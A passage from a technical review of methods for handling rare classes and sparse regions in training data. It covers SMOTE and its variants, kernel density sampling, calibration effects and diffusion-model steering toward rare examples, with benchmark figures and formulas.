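A 2026 benchmark by Intharah and colleagues shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. They compared SMOTE against no resampling on 106 datasets with six learning algorithms, for a total of 636 dataset-learner pairs. They resampled only inside the training folds.

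| Measure | What it rewards | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Catching both classes at the threshold in use | 83.5% |
| F1 | Catching the rare class with few false alarms | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | Ranking rare examples above common ones | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | Keeping false alarms low among the highest scores | 34.3% |
| Brier score | Accurate probabilities | at most 26.1% |

SMOTE clearly does better on the measure most sensitive to a shifted threshold. It does better only about half the time on ROC-AUC, which ignores the threshold, and usually does worse on PR-AUC and the Brier score.

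Intharah and colleagues also looked separately at random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees and are among the strongest methods for tabular data. With either method, tuning the threshold on the training data gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04. Class weights did neither better nor worse than SMOTE on any of the four measures compared.

They then tried TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables, which predicts the labels of a new table in a single pass. On 38 tasks, adding SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and made its probabilities less accurate. Without SMOTE, it ranked examples better than the random forest or gradient boosting, so here SMOTE made the best available model worse. They ran each learner in only one configuration, so the exact margins are somewhat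 uncertain.

More elaborate generators haven't done much better. In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026) compared SMOTE and several variants with class weights, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model. They trained random forests and scored them by PR-AUC. On 11 of 13 tabular datasets, no method clearly beat doing nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

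Some of the evidence in favour of oversampling is good. Kovács (2019) tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, none of the methods his own. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE averaged higher than no resampling for every learner and every measure. Average ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a single decision tree. A shifted threshold can't explain these gains, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The best of the other methods beat plain SMOTE by less than 0.01.

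One difference is the choice of learner. Kovács used nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a single decision tree and a small neural network, but no random forest or gradient boosting. A single tree gives the same score to every example in a leaf, so with few rare examples its ranking is crude. Sakho and colleagues suggest that synthetic points, which differ slightly from one another, allow more splits than exact copies do. That should matter less for a forest, which already averages many different trees. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) found that balancing helped weak learners but not strong ones.

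The conclusion also depends on how a study summarizes its results. Kovács compared averages, while Intharah and colleagues counted wins. If a method gains 0.10 on 40 datasets and loses 0.01 on 60, its average rises by 0.034 although it loses more often than it wins. Both summaries would be correct, but an analyst with one dataset would want to know whether the method helps or hurts on that dataset.

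The baseline matters at least as much. Kovács's comparison included neither class weights nor a tuned threshold, and papers that propose new methods rarely include either. Of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, one compared its method with plain class weights and three with a moved threshold. Comparisons with no resampling have also become less common, falling from 86% of the studies before 2010 to 54% of those since 2021. In 29 papers that reported scores for both their own method and SMOTE, the new method did better in 79% of the comparisons that were not ties. But 68 of 69 papers proposing a method declared it the best overall, so this figure reflects how people write such papers more than how well the methods work.

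The number of rare examples is another likely reason. Sakho and colleagues made 18 harder versions of their tables by deleting rare examples at random. On four of these, and on the two original tables with the smallest share of rare examples, at least one rebalancing method beat no rebalancing by more than the standard deviation of the score without rebalancing. The clearest case was a speech dataset cut to about 40 rare examples. PR-AUC was 0.198 with no rebalancing, 0.211 with class weights, 0.224 with SMOTE and 0.269 with a variant that can place points beyond the observed ones. But on a housing dataset also cut to 1% rare examples, SMOTE lowered PR-AUC from 0.298 to 0.242, while the same variant raised it to 0.322. They drew each reduced dataset only once, so the methods might have ranked differently with another draw of 40 examples.

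So on tabular data, generation is most likely to help when real examples are very few in absolute terms or the learner is weak. With a strong learner and a few hundred rare examples, the tuned threshold is the baseline to beat. However, all these experiments studied rare classes and drew their test data from the same distribution as the training data, so they are weaker evidence about a region that the training data missed but the target distribution contains.

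### Damage to predicted probabilities

Many models must give a probability as well as a yes or no. A patient deciding on surgery, for example, wants to know whether the risk of cancer is 5% or 50%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Balancing the classes damages calibration in a way that can be calculated in advance.

Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class in the real data. Making the classes equal multiplies the number of rare examples, relative to the common ones, by $(1-\pi)/\pi$. The odds that the model learns go up by the same factor, so a true probability $p$ turns into $p'$, where

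$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If 4% of patients have a disease, the factor is 24. A patient with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 73%. A prediction of 50% from the balanced model therefore corresponds to a prediction of $\pi$ from the original one, which is why balancing and moving the threshold have such similar effects.

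The ovarian cancer data fit this formula closely. The training set had 2,177 benign and 518 malignant tumours, so balancing should multiply the odds by 4.2 and add 1.44 to the log-odds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. It was 0.05 or 0.06 for the models trained on the original data, and between −1.32 and −1.50 for those trained on balanced data.

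They also calculated what this would mean for patients, using a quantity called net benefit:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{TP} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\text{FP}}{N},$$

where TP and FP are the numbers of patients treated rightly and wrongly, $N$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the risk above which a doctor treats. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so a doctor who followed them would have done more harm than one who treated nobody.

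The problem extends beyond logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with several machine-learning algorithms, and in every scenario the models trained without any correction were at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones, according to Intharah and colleagues. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used undersampling, copying and SMOTE to balance the classes in ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the three methods improved ROC-AUC systematically, and SMOTE lowered it by about 0.01. All three worsened the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1), typically by 0.03 to 0.08.

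In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, 4% of people had the condition, so predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.04. A gradient-boosting model scored 0.027 when trained on the original data, 0.043 with SMOTE and 0.162 with copying. Its ROC-AUC was 0.83 without balancing and 0.82 or 0.83 with it, so an analyst who looked only at that measure would hardly have noticed a difference.

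Intharah and colleagues report that two further clinical studies from 2026, one with more than 1.8 million surgical patients, reached the same conclusion. In their own search of the medical literature, they found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that calibration was worse with oversampling, but four found no harm and one had mixed results.

An analyst can try to correct the probabilities by applying the formula in reverse. That works for copying and undersampling if the model has learned the balanced data accurately. SMOTE's effect is harder to reverse because it also changes where the rare examples lie, and Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration didn't always repair the models in their simulations. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal classes, but they suggest that a milder ratio, something like one to four, might distort the probabilities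 less. In the 4% example, that ratio would multiply the odds by 6 instead of 24. Class weights shift the odds just as copying does, so of the remedies for a rare class, only moving the threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies within a single sparse region. If an analyst doubles the number of positive examples there and adds no negative ones, the model's odds for that region will roughly double, even if the classes remain balanced overall. To avoid this, the generator has to produce both labels in their true proportion for that region, which an analyst can estimate only roughly from a handful of real examples.

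## Generating between and around observed examples

The simplest generators use only the coordinates of the examples already in the training set. They place new points either between real examples, as SMOTE does, or scattered closely around each one. The two approaches behave very differently at the edge of the data.

Intharah and colleagues break SMOTE down into six decisions. Four determine where the new points go: which real examples serve as seeds, how many points each seed gets, which neighbour it is paired with, and where each new point lands. The other two are whether to filter the points afterwards and whether to generate repeatedly during training. SMOTE treats all seeds alike, picks one of a seed's five nearest neighbours at random and puts the new point anywhere on the line between the two. Of the 37 methods they analysed, 24 change the choice of seeds, 21 the number of points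 per seed, 22 the neighbour and 13 the placement. Variants published since 2018 change 3.6 of the six decisions on average, compared with 1.7 for those published before 2010. When a method that changes several decisions beats SMOTE, the comparison doesn't show which of the changes helped.

### Choosing seeds and neighbours

Borderline-SMOTE, from 2005, uses only seeds near the boundary between the classes, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. It works as follows:

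1. For each rare example, find its $m$ nearest neighbours in the whole training set and count how many belong to the common class.
2. Keep the example as a seed if at least half of the neighbours, but not all of them, belong to the common class.
3. Interpolate between each seed and one of its nearest rare-class neighbours, as in SMOTE.

With $m = 10$, the seeds are the rare examples with five to nine common-class neighbours. The method skips an example with ten such neighbours because it may be an error or an outlier. A second version can also interpolate towards a common-class neighbour, but at most halfway, so the new point stays closer to the seed than to that neighbour.

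ADASYN, from 2008, keeps all the seeds and changes how many points each one gets. If $m_i$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours of the rare example $x_i$ belong to the common class, then

$$r_i = \frac{m_i}{k}, \qquad g_i = G\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j},$$

where $G$ is the total number of points to generate and $g_i$ is the number for this seed. Suppose there are three seeds, with one, two and five common-class examples among their five nearest neighbours. The ratios are 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so out of 80 new points the seeds get 10, 20 and 50. The seed that gets the most is completely surrounded by the other class, and Borderline-SMOTE would have skipped it.

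Both methods target regions where the classes meet, which are not necessarily sparse. A rare example at the edge of the data may have only rare-class neighbours, however far away they are. Its ratio is then 0, so ADASYN generates nothing from it. Chung and colleagues' procedure is better suited to gaps because it allocates new points by the estimated number of missing examples. It uses SMOTE or a kernel density estimate to place them.

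Another limit of SMOTE is that the lines between examples cover very little of a space with several dimensions. If three rare examples form a triangle, SMOTE can put points on its sides but never in the middle. *Simplicial SMOTE* (Kachan, Savchenko and Gusev, 2025) fills the middle by mixing more than two examples at once. It finds groups of examples that are all neighbours of one another, draws random weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. In the paper's tests, this raised the F1 score over plain SMOTE by an average of 4.5% for nearest-neighbour classifiers and 5% for gradient boosting. An average of real examples can't be more extreme than all of them, so this method, like SMOTE, can't generate points beyond the edge of the data.

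### Placing points past the neighbour

Morillo-Salas, Morán-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE k-out*, deliberately place some points beyond the neighbour, on the same line. For each seed, their method makes several candidates, some between the two real examples ("inner") and some past the neighbour ("outer"). It adds each candidate to the training set temporarily and calculates how much the classes overlap. One of their two measures of overlap is

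$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \max_f r_f}, \qquad r_f = \frac{(\mu_{f,1} - \mu_{f,2})^2}{\sigma_{f,1}^2 + \sigma_{f,2}^2},$$

where $\mu_{f,c}$ and $\sigma_{f,c}^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $f$ in class $c$. It keeps the candidate with the lowest $C$ and repeats until there are enough points.

This rule can add points where no real rare example would occur. Suppose there is one feature, the common class has mean 0 and variance 25, and the only two rare examples lie at 8 and 10. An inner candidate at 9 gives $r = 3.2$, while outer candidates at 7 and 11 give 2.6 and 3.5. The method therefore adds the point at 11, which makes the classes look easier to separate, but $r$ does not depend on whether real rare examples ever occur there.

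The experiments covered twelve small tables, in which the common class was between 2 and 11 times as large as the rare one. With 60% outer points, accuracy averaged 4.4% higher than with plain SMOTE, and the F-measure 3.1% higher. Support vector machines gained most (7.3% in accuracy) and decision trees least (2.3%). Even with no outer points, the method gained 1.5% in accuracy, so about a third of the improvement seems to come from choosing among candidates rather than going past the neighbour. Morillo-Salas and colleagues compared their method only with plain SMOTE, so the results don't show whether it beats training on the original data. Their test examples also came from the same distribution as the training data.

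Sakho and colleagues' Multivariate Gaussian SMOTE, which did well on the reduced speech and housing tables, goes beyond the observed points in a different way. It takes a seed and its nearest neighbours, calculates their mean and covariance, and draws a point from the normal distribution with those values. The new points spread in every direction in which the neighbours vary, including outwards. The method doesn't reliably improve results, though. On a credit-card fraud table, its PR-AUC was 0.747, against 0.776 with no rebalancing.

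### Adding noise around real examples

To draw from a kernel density estimate, a program picks a real example at random and then draws from the bump on that example. With one feature and a normal (bell-shaped) bump of width $h$, this gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + h\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The program never has to calculate the density itself.

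Everything now depends on $h$. A common choice is the normal-reference rule,

$$h = 1.06\,\sigma\, n^{-1/5},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. The rule gives roughly the best width if the data really follow a normal distribution. For $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 100$, $n^{-1/5}$ is 0.398 and $h$ is about 4.2. If the program picks the highest record, half of its draws land above that record, and about 16% land more than 4.2 above it. SMOTE can never do this, since all its points lie between two records.

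For roughly normal data, only about one draw in a hundred lands above the highest record, because the program must first pick that record or one close to it. This rate is about right, since a new real record from the same source would exceed the previous 100 about once in 101 tries. The noise can also produce impossible values. If the feature is age and the program picks a three-year-old, nearly a quarter of the resulting ages are negative.

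With several features, the noise should follow the correlations in the data, or a new point may combine a tall person's height with a small child's weight. In *Kernel density estimation based sampling for imbalanced class distribution*, Kamalov (2019) used a standard software package that gives the noise the same shape as the data and scales its width to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$ standard deviations, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of features. With 100 examples, the width is 0.40 standard deviations for one feature, 0.72 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. With twenty features, the noise around each example is therefore almost as wide as the whole class, and many generated points will land where no real example would.

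Kamalov compared density sampling with SMOTE in simulations with two and three features, where this problem is small. On two nearly separable classes of 500 and 100 points, a small neural network had a ROC-AUC of 0.757 without resampling, 0.830 with SMOTE and 0.871 with density sampling. With three features, the scores were closer, at 0.875 for SMOTE, 0.883 for plain copying and 0.890 for density sampling.

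### What SMOTE produces in large samples

Sakho and colleagues worked out mathematically what SMOTE generates as the number $n$ of rare examples grows. Some of the news is good. If the number of neighbours $K$ stays at its default of 5, the distribution of the synthetic points approaches the true distribution of the rare class. But it does so largely because the synthetic points approach their own seeds. For data in a ball of radius $R$ with $d \ge 2$ features, and any $\gamma$ between 0 and $1/d$,

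$$P\big(\lVert Z - X_c \rVert > 12R\,(K/n)^{\gamma}\big) \le (K/n)^{2/d - 2\gamma},$$

where $Z$ is the synthetic point and $X_c$ its seed. In other words, the distance between them shrinks roughly in proportion to $(K/n)^{1/d}$. The reason is simple: as the data fill up, the five nearest neighbours get closer, and so does everything on the lines to them.

How quickly synthetic points get closer to their seeds as rare examples are added depends heavily on the number of features. Going from 100 rare examples to 10,000 cuts the distance to a tenth with two features, but only by about a fifth with twenty. Near-copying is therefore a problem when rare examples are plentiful and features are few, rather than when an analyst has 40 rare examples and twenty features.

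Sakho and colleagues illustrated the effect with points spread evenly over a square. They measured how far synthetic points lay from the nearest real one, and compared this with the distance for fresh points drawn from the square. In settings where $K$ grew with $n$, the synthetic points became more like fresh ones as the sample grew. With $K = 5$ they did not, and they were less varied than in the other settings.

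A larger $K$ makes the points more varied but worsens another problem, which is that SMOTE generates too few points near the edge of the data. Most lines from a seed near the edge lead inwards, so a new point ends up near the edge only if it stays close to that seed or if the neighbour happens to lie along the edge too. For a class spread over a ball, with a density between two positive constants, the theorem says that the density of synthetic points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the surface is at most a constant times

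$$\frac{n-1}{K}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\right)^{1/4}.$$

This goes to zero at the surface, while the density of real examples doesn't.

The theorem proves that the thinning exists, but not that it matters in practice. For three features, $K = 5$ and an even spread over a ball of radius 1, the bound is about $0.89\,n\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With 100 examples, the bound falls below the true density only within about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ of the surface. The real effect could be much larger, but the formula doesn't give its size. Tuning $K$ separately for each real dataset didn't reliably improve predictions.

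### Interpolation with many features

With many features, SMOTE no longer copies its seeds, but it distorts the class in other ways. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, studied data such as gene measurements, which can have thousands of features and fewer than 300 patients. In such data an example's nearest neighbours are hardly closer than any other example, so the seed and its neighbour behave like two independent draws. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, a point at a random position $\lambda$ between them has variance

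$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\big]\,\sigma^2 = \left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\right)\sigma^2 = \tfrac23\,\sigma^2.$$

The synthetic points have the right average but are too close to it. Noisy copies drawn from a density estimate are instead too spread out, with a variance of $\sigma^2 + h^2$.

The lost third of the variance matters most for methods that classify by distance. With 300 unrelated features of variance 1 and no difference between the classes, the squared distance from a test example averages $300 \times 2 = 600$ to a real example and $300 \times \tfrac53 = 500$ to a synthetic one. In a simulation like this, the nearest neighbour of every test example was synthetic, so a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned every example to the rare class. With 1,000 features, Blagus and Lusa found that such classifiers put most examples in the rare class, however rare it was. Cutting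 the data to 40 selected features fixed this, and SMOTE then helped. For most other classifiers, SMOTE had almost no effect on high-dimensional data.

SMOTE also makes differences between the classes look more certain than they are. It adds rows without new observations and reduces the variance, so a standard statistical test gives smaller p-values.

Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, compare SMOTE with plain copying. They derive upper limits on how much worse a model does than the best possible one when both classes are equally common in use. The limit for SMOTE contains everything in the limit for copying plus an extra term of order

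$$N_1^{-1/d},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples. For 10,000 rare examples this is 0.01 with two features and 0.63 with twenty. For comparison, the error from ordinary sampling typically shrinks like $N_1^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 in both cases. They conclude that copying is usually the better choice unless the data have few features.

A higher upper limit on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is higher. The full formula contains a factor of $5^d$, so it gives no useful numerical guarantee beyond a few features. It also assumes that predictions change smoothly with the inputs, which rules out decision trees. The simulations are more convincing. With two normally distributed classes, one making up 10% of the data, logistic regression had a larger excess error after SMOTE than after copying in almost every run, and the gap grew with the number of features.

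These results suggest a fairly narrow use for interpolation, which is filling gaps between real examples of the same class. With few features and plenty of data, it adds little to copying existing examples, and with many features it pulls the class towards its centre. It also barely extends the edge of the class, which matters more when there are many features. With all 14 features of the Naval dataset, for example, nearly all the test points lay outside the convex hull of the training points, where interpolation cannot reach.

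### Four tests on biased training data

Chung and colleagues tested these generators on training sets that were missing part of the target distribution, whereas most experiments test them on a rare class, using test data that resembles the training set. For each dataset, they estimated how many examples were missing from each bucket and compared three ways to use that estimate: giving existing examples more weight, generating new ones with SMOTE, or drawing new ones from a kernel density estimate.

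| Data | Task and source of bias | Result on the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Predict fuel consumption; training records mostly from one of three cities | Density sampling greatly reduced the error, SMOTE did not do very well, weighting did worst |
| Cats and dogs | Tell the animals apart; black cats and non-black dogs missing from training | Synthetic examples worked well, weighting helped only slightly |
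| Basketball players | Relate height to weight; 471 records from crowd workers, tested on all 439 active players | Density sampling and SMOTE about equal to no correction |
| Films | Predict revenue from budget; 300 records from crowd workers for 1995–2018, tested on films of 1995–2015 | Density sampling and SMOTE both reduced the error |

The cars are the clearest example of generating values beyond those observed. Chung and colleagues attribute density sampling's success to its ability to generate such values, which SMOTE lacks. Their explanation fits the theory, since the cars from the other two cities probably had values that the first city's cars did not.

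They found the failure of weighting surprising, because weighting doesn't invent values. The way they calculate the weights may partly explain the failure. In their example, three buckets with 150, 400 and 50 missing examples get weights of 1/4, 2/3 and 1/12. A bucket with nothing missing would get a weight of 0, so its real examples would have no effect on training. To make up for missing examples without discarding real ones, the weight should be 1 plus the number missing divided by the number seen. A bucket with 200 examples seen and 50 missing would then get a weight of 1.25.

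For the pet pictures, they also tried two older methods that weight the training pictures by comparing them with unlabelled test pictures. Even with access to the test pictures, these methods barely helped, because there were almost no black cats to give more weight to. Synthetic pictures did help, but it isn't clear why, since they were blurred and averaging non-black cats doesn't produce a black cat. They may have helped as noisy copies do, by making the network rely less on exact pixel values. Adding random examples did not have the same effect, but a comparison with blurred copies of the real pictures would have been more informative.

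On the basketball data, density sampling gave the smallest gap between training and test error, which Chung and colleagues count as a success. But its test error was about the same as without any correction, so the gap can only have narrowed because the training error went up. This made training error a better estimate of test error, but it didn't make the model more accurate.

They expect their methods to work best when the bias is systematic. If examples are missing at random, no bucket stands out, and the procedure becomes ordinary oversampling. If the target distribution lies far from the training data, density sampling can mislead the model because it adds examples where there were already training data. They also say that, at worst, generating examples usually does little harm. Four datasets with fairly simple models are thin support for such a general claim, though the results on all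 four are consistent with it.

### Generating in a learned representation

The cats are blurred because interpolating the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure. One way to avoid this is to work with embeddings instead. A neural network trained on many pictures can turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that pictures with similar content lie close together. Points between or around embeddings are more likely to correspond to something real, and a classifier can learn from them directly, without anyone turning them back into pictures.

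*Efficient Long-Tail Learning in Latent Space by sampling Synthetic Data* (Sharma, 2025) applies this to "long-tailed" image collections, in which a few classes have many pictures and most have few. The method uses OpenCLIP, a pretrained image model, without changing it. It scales every embedding to length 1, so that they all lie on a sphere, and generates new embeddings for the smaller classes until all classes are the same size. It then trains a linear classifier on the real and synthetic embeddings together.

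Ordinary noise would push points off the sphere, so Sharma uses a bump made for spheres, the von Mises–Fisher distribution. A number $\kappa$ sets how narrow it is. For each embedding $z_i$ with nearest same-class neighbour $z_j$,

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\bar R\,(d - \bar R^2)}{1 - \bar R^2}, \qquad \bar R = \left\lVert \tfrac12 (z_i + z_j) \right\rVert.$$

If the angle between the two embeddings is $\theta$, then $\bar R = \cos(\theta/2)$, and this choice of $\kappa$ makes the average cosine between a new point and its seed equal to $\bar R$. A typical new point therefore lies about half as far from the seed as the neighbour does, but in a random direction. New points spread widely around isolated examples and stay close to crowded ones, whereas the normal-reference rule uses the same width for every example.

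On CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the largest class had 100 times as many training pictures as the smallest in the hardest version. The accuracy of the linear classifier depended on the method as follows:

| Training embeddings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real ones only | 84.1% |
| Copies added | 87.3% |
| Ordinary density sampling | 86.9% |
| SMOTE | 88.7% |
| Density sampling on the sphere | 89.1% |

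Copying alone provides about two-thirds of the improvement. The spherical method beats SMOTE by only 0.4 points, about 39 of the 10,000 test pictures, which could be luck because there is only one figure for each method. When the largest class was only ten times the size of the smallest, all five results lay between 90.7% and 91.4%. The image model made a bigger difference than the generator. With a smaller OpenCLIP model, the same method reached 83.5% on the hardest version.

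SMOTE did better than copying here, although Xia and Klusowski would recommend copying for embeddings with hundreds of features. A likely explanation is that embeddings of similar pictures vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so their nearest neighbours are close. The number of features can therefore be a poor guide to whether interpolation will work.

The generator in this method uses only the training set, but the image model was trained on a huge number of other pictures, so it adds outside information that pixels and SMOTE lack. For instance, if the image model has learned to place black cats near white cats, points generated around a white cat's embedding may be useful for black cats too.

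The method also inherits the image model's weaknesses. On Places-LT, a collection of scene images, its accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 51.5% for the best method that adjusted the image model itself. For the classes with the fewest images, the figures were 47.0% and 51.6%. Sharma suspects that the fixed embeddings of some similar types of scene overlap. New points generated around an embedding where two classes overlap are as likely to resemble the wrong class as the right one.

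## Generating rare examples with learned models

SMOTE and density sampling place new points by a fixed rule. A generative model instead learns from many examples what pictures or records look like, then makes new ones from random numbers. Most recent work on rare examples uses diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step.

To train such a model, a program takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

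$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, often 1,000. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate, the program starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \sigma_t z.$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is a slightly cleaner picture, calculated from the predicted noise, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small dose of fresh noise. At any step, the program can also estimate the finished picture by removing all of the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ at once:

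$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

For a well-trained network, this estimate is close to the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one.

### Why generators mostly return common examples

A perfect generator would produce rare pictures only as often as they occur in its training data. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) reports that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, comes close to this. If one training picture in 10,000 lies in a sparse region, an analyst who wants 500 new pictures from that region must generate about five million and search through them.

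Real generators often do worse than this, because sparse regions give them few examples to learn from. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that diffusion models and generative adversarial networks both tend to under-represent such regions.

Um, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Don't Play Favorites*, show what happens to rare features during denoising. They added heavy noise to celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset and calculated $\hat x_0$. For ordinary faces, the estimate kept the pose and gender. For unusual faces, it replaced the unusual features with common ones. This happens because $\hat x_0$ is an average. If 95% of the faces that fit a noisy picture are bare-headed, the average shows barely any hat. Averaging alone doesn't prevent the model from generating hats, because the fresh noise can still move a picture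 towards one, and an ideal model would produce them at the true rate. The averaging also provides a way to identify rare pictures, which Um and colleagues later used to steer generation.

Rare examples disappear faster if people train new generators on the output of old ones. If several rounds reduce the standard deviation of a normal distribution by 10%, values more than one original standard deviation above the mean become 16% less common, but values more than three above it become 68% less common. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), the variance eventually shrinks to zero if synthetic data replace all the real data in every round. Adding fresh real data can prevent this. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were real.

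A rare class can suffer such losses even when its total looks right. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a small generator six times on 128 pictures of T-shirts and bags, 72 of them real and 56 from the previous generator, adding noise to the generated pictures before each round. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final output as bags, about the right share, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Without the added noise, the figure was 82%. In this case the rare class lost typical bags from its centre and gained odd bags and misclassified shirts at its edge. This is mainly a danger for people who keep reusing the enlarged dataset, since an analyst who fits a generator once to enlarge one dataset runs only a single round.

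### Steering with two classifiers

An analyst can make rare pictures more likely without retraining the generator, by adding a small push to each denoising step. Sehwag and colleagues first needed a measure of rarity. The diffusion model's own likelihood estimates agreed poorly with the distances between neighbouring pictures, so they used a classifier's embeddings $f(x)$ instead. They fitted a normal distribution with mean $m_y$ and covariance $C_y$ to each class $y$ and defined the "hardness" of a picture as its negative log-density:

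$$H(x,y) = \tfrac12\Big[(f(x)-m_y)^\top C_y^{-1}(f(x)-m_y) + \ln\det C_y + k\ln 2\pi\Big],$$

where $k$ is the length of the embedding. A high value means that few training pictures of the same class look similar. Each denoising step then becomes

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \sigma_t z + s_1\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^{*}L_1 + s_2\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^{*}L_2,$$

$$L_1 = \log\frac{e^{H(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{H(x,j)/\tau}}, \qquad L_2 = -\log\frac{e^{H'(x,1)/\tau}}{e^{H'(x,0)/\tau}+e^{H'(x,1)/\tau}}.$$

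The symbol $\nabla^{*}$ stands for a gradient scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. The first push, with strength $s_1$, makes the picture unusual for its class. The second push makes the picture look more real, using the hardness $H'$ from another classifier that distinguishes real pictures (labeled 1) from generated ones (labeled 0).

The second push is necessary because badly generated pictures are also unusual. When Sehwag and colleagues raised $s_1$ alone, hardness increased, but at high settings the pictures lost coherence. With $s_1$ fixed at 0.5, raising $s_2$ from 0 to 2 moved more of the pictures back into the region that real ones occupy. They chose 0.5 for both. With these settings, generating 5,000 pictures in the hardest of three ranges took 2.8 days on one graphics processor, compared with 16.8 days when generating at random and discarding pictures outside that range.

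They also checked whether the generator had copied its training data. The average distance from a steered picture to the nearest training picture was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for new real photographs, and they found no copies among the 500 closest pairs. This is good evidence against copying, but unrealistic pictures would also be far from the training data.

In several cases, the nearest real pictures belonged to a different class. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to poor embeddings in sparse regions. Another possible explanation is that $L_1$ also rises when the picture becomes less unusual for the *other* classes, so the push can move a picture towards the wrong class while its label stays the same. The generator also sometimes made pictures rare by zooming, changing the colours or switching the background, and a classifier may not need more examples of that kind of variation.

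### Steering by reconstruction error

Um and colleagues measure rarity without class labels. They add noise to a picture, calculate the estimate $\hat x_0$, and take the distance between the estimate and the original as the picture's "minority score". With squared distance, the formulas above give

$$\lVert \hat x_0 - x_0\rVert^2 = \frac{1-a_t}{a_t}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon\rVert^2.$$

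The score is the network's prediction error multiplied by a constant, so steering towards high scores means steering to where the generator is least accurate.

In the 2023 method, they sort the training pictures into levels by score and train a classifier to recognise the level $\ell$ from a noisy picture. During generation, they replace the gradient of the log-density, which the noise prediction supplies, by

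$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + w\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\ell \mid x_t).$$

The user chooses a rarity level $\ell$ and a strength $w$. A higher $w$ makes the pictures match the chosen level more closely, so if the user chooses the most common level, increasing $w$ makes the pictures more ordinary.

Training that extra classifier took the equivalent of 40 days on one graphics processor, even for ImageNet pictures only 64 pixels wide. In *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, Um and Ye (2024) avoid this by calculating the score during generation. At a given step, they estimate the finished picture, add noise to the estimate, denoise it again and measure how much it has changed. The gradient of that change gives the direction of the push. Doing this at every fifth step works almost as well as doing it at every step.

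Both papers measure quality by comparing the generated pictures with the rarest real ones, meaning those farthest from their neighbours. Their main metric is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings and is 0 if they match. On CelebA, the distance was 75.4 for ordinary generation, 27.3 for the 2023 method and 18.6 for the 2024 method. On photographs of bedrooms, the corresponding distances were 63.3, 41.8 and 35.8. On brain scans, where the rare cases showed conditions such as severe brain shrinkage, the 2023 method reduced the distance only from 21.7 to 19.7.

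Stronger steering brought the generated pictures closer to the rare real ones as a group, but many individual pictures fell outside the region that the real ones covered. In one test, Um and Ye raised the steering strength from 0 to 6, and the Fréchet distance fell from 84.5 to 34.0, but only 56% of the pictures lay within that region. Weakening the steering towards the end of generation, when the model works on fine details, raised that share to 87%, while the distance rose only to 37.8.

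### Rare for the generator, the world or the target

A picture can be rare in a generator's training set and still be quite ordinary. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, give the example of a dog on a white background. They measure rarity with an external image model instead, using the score

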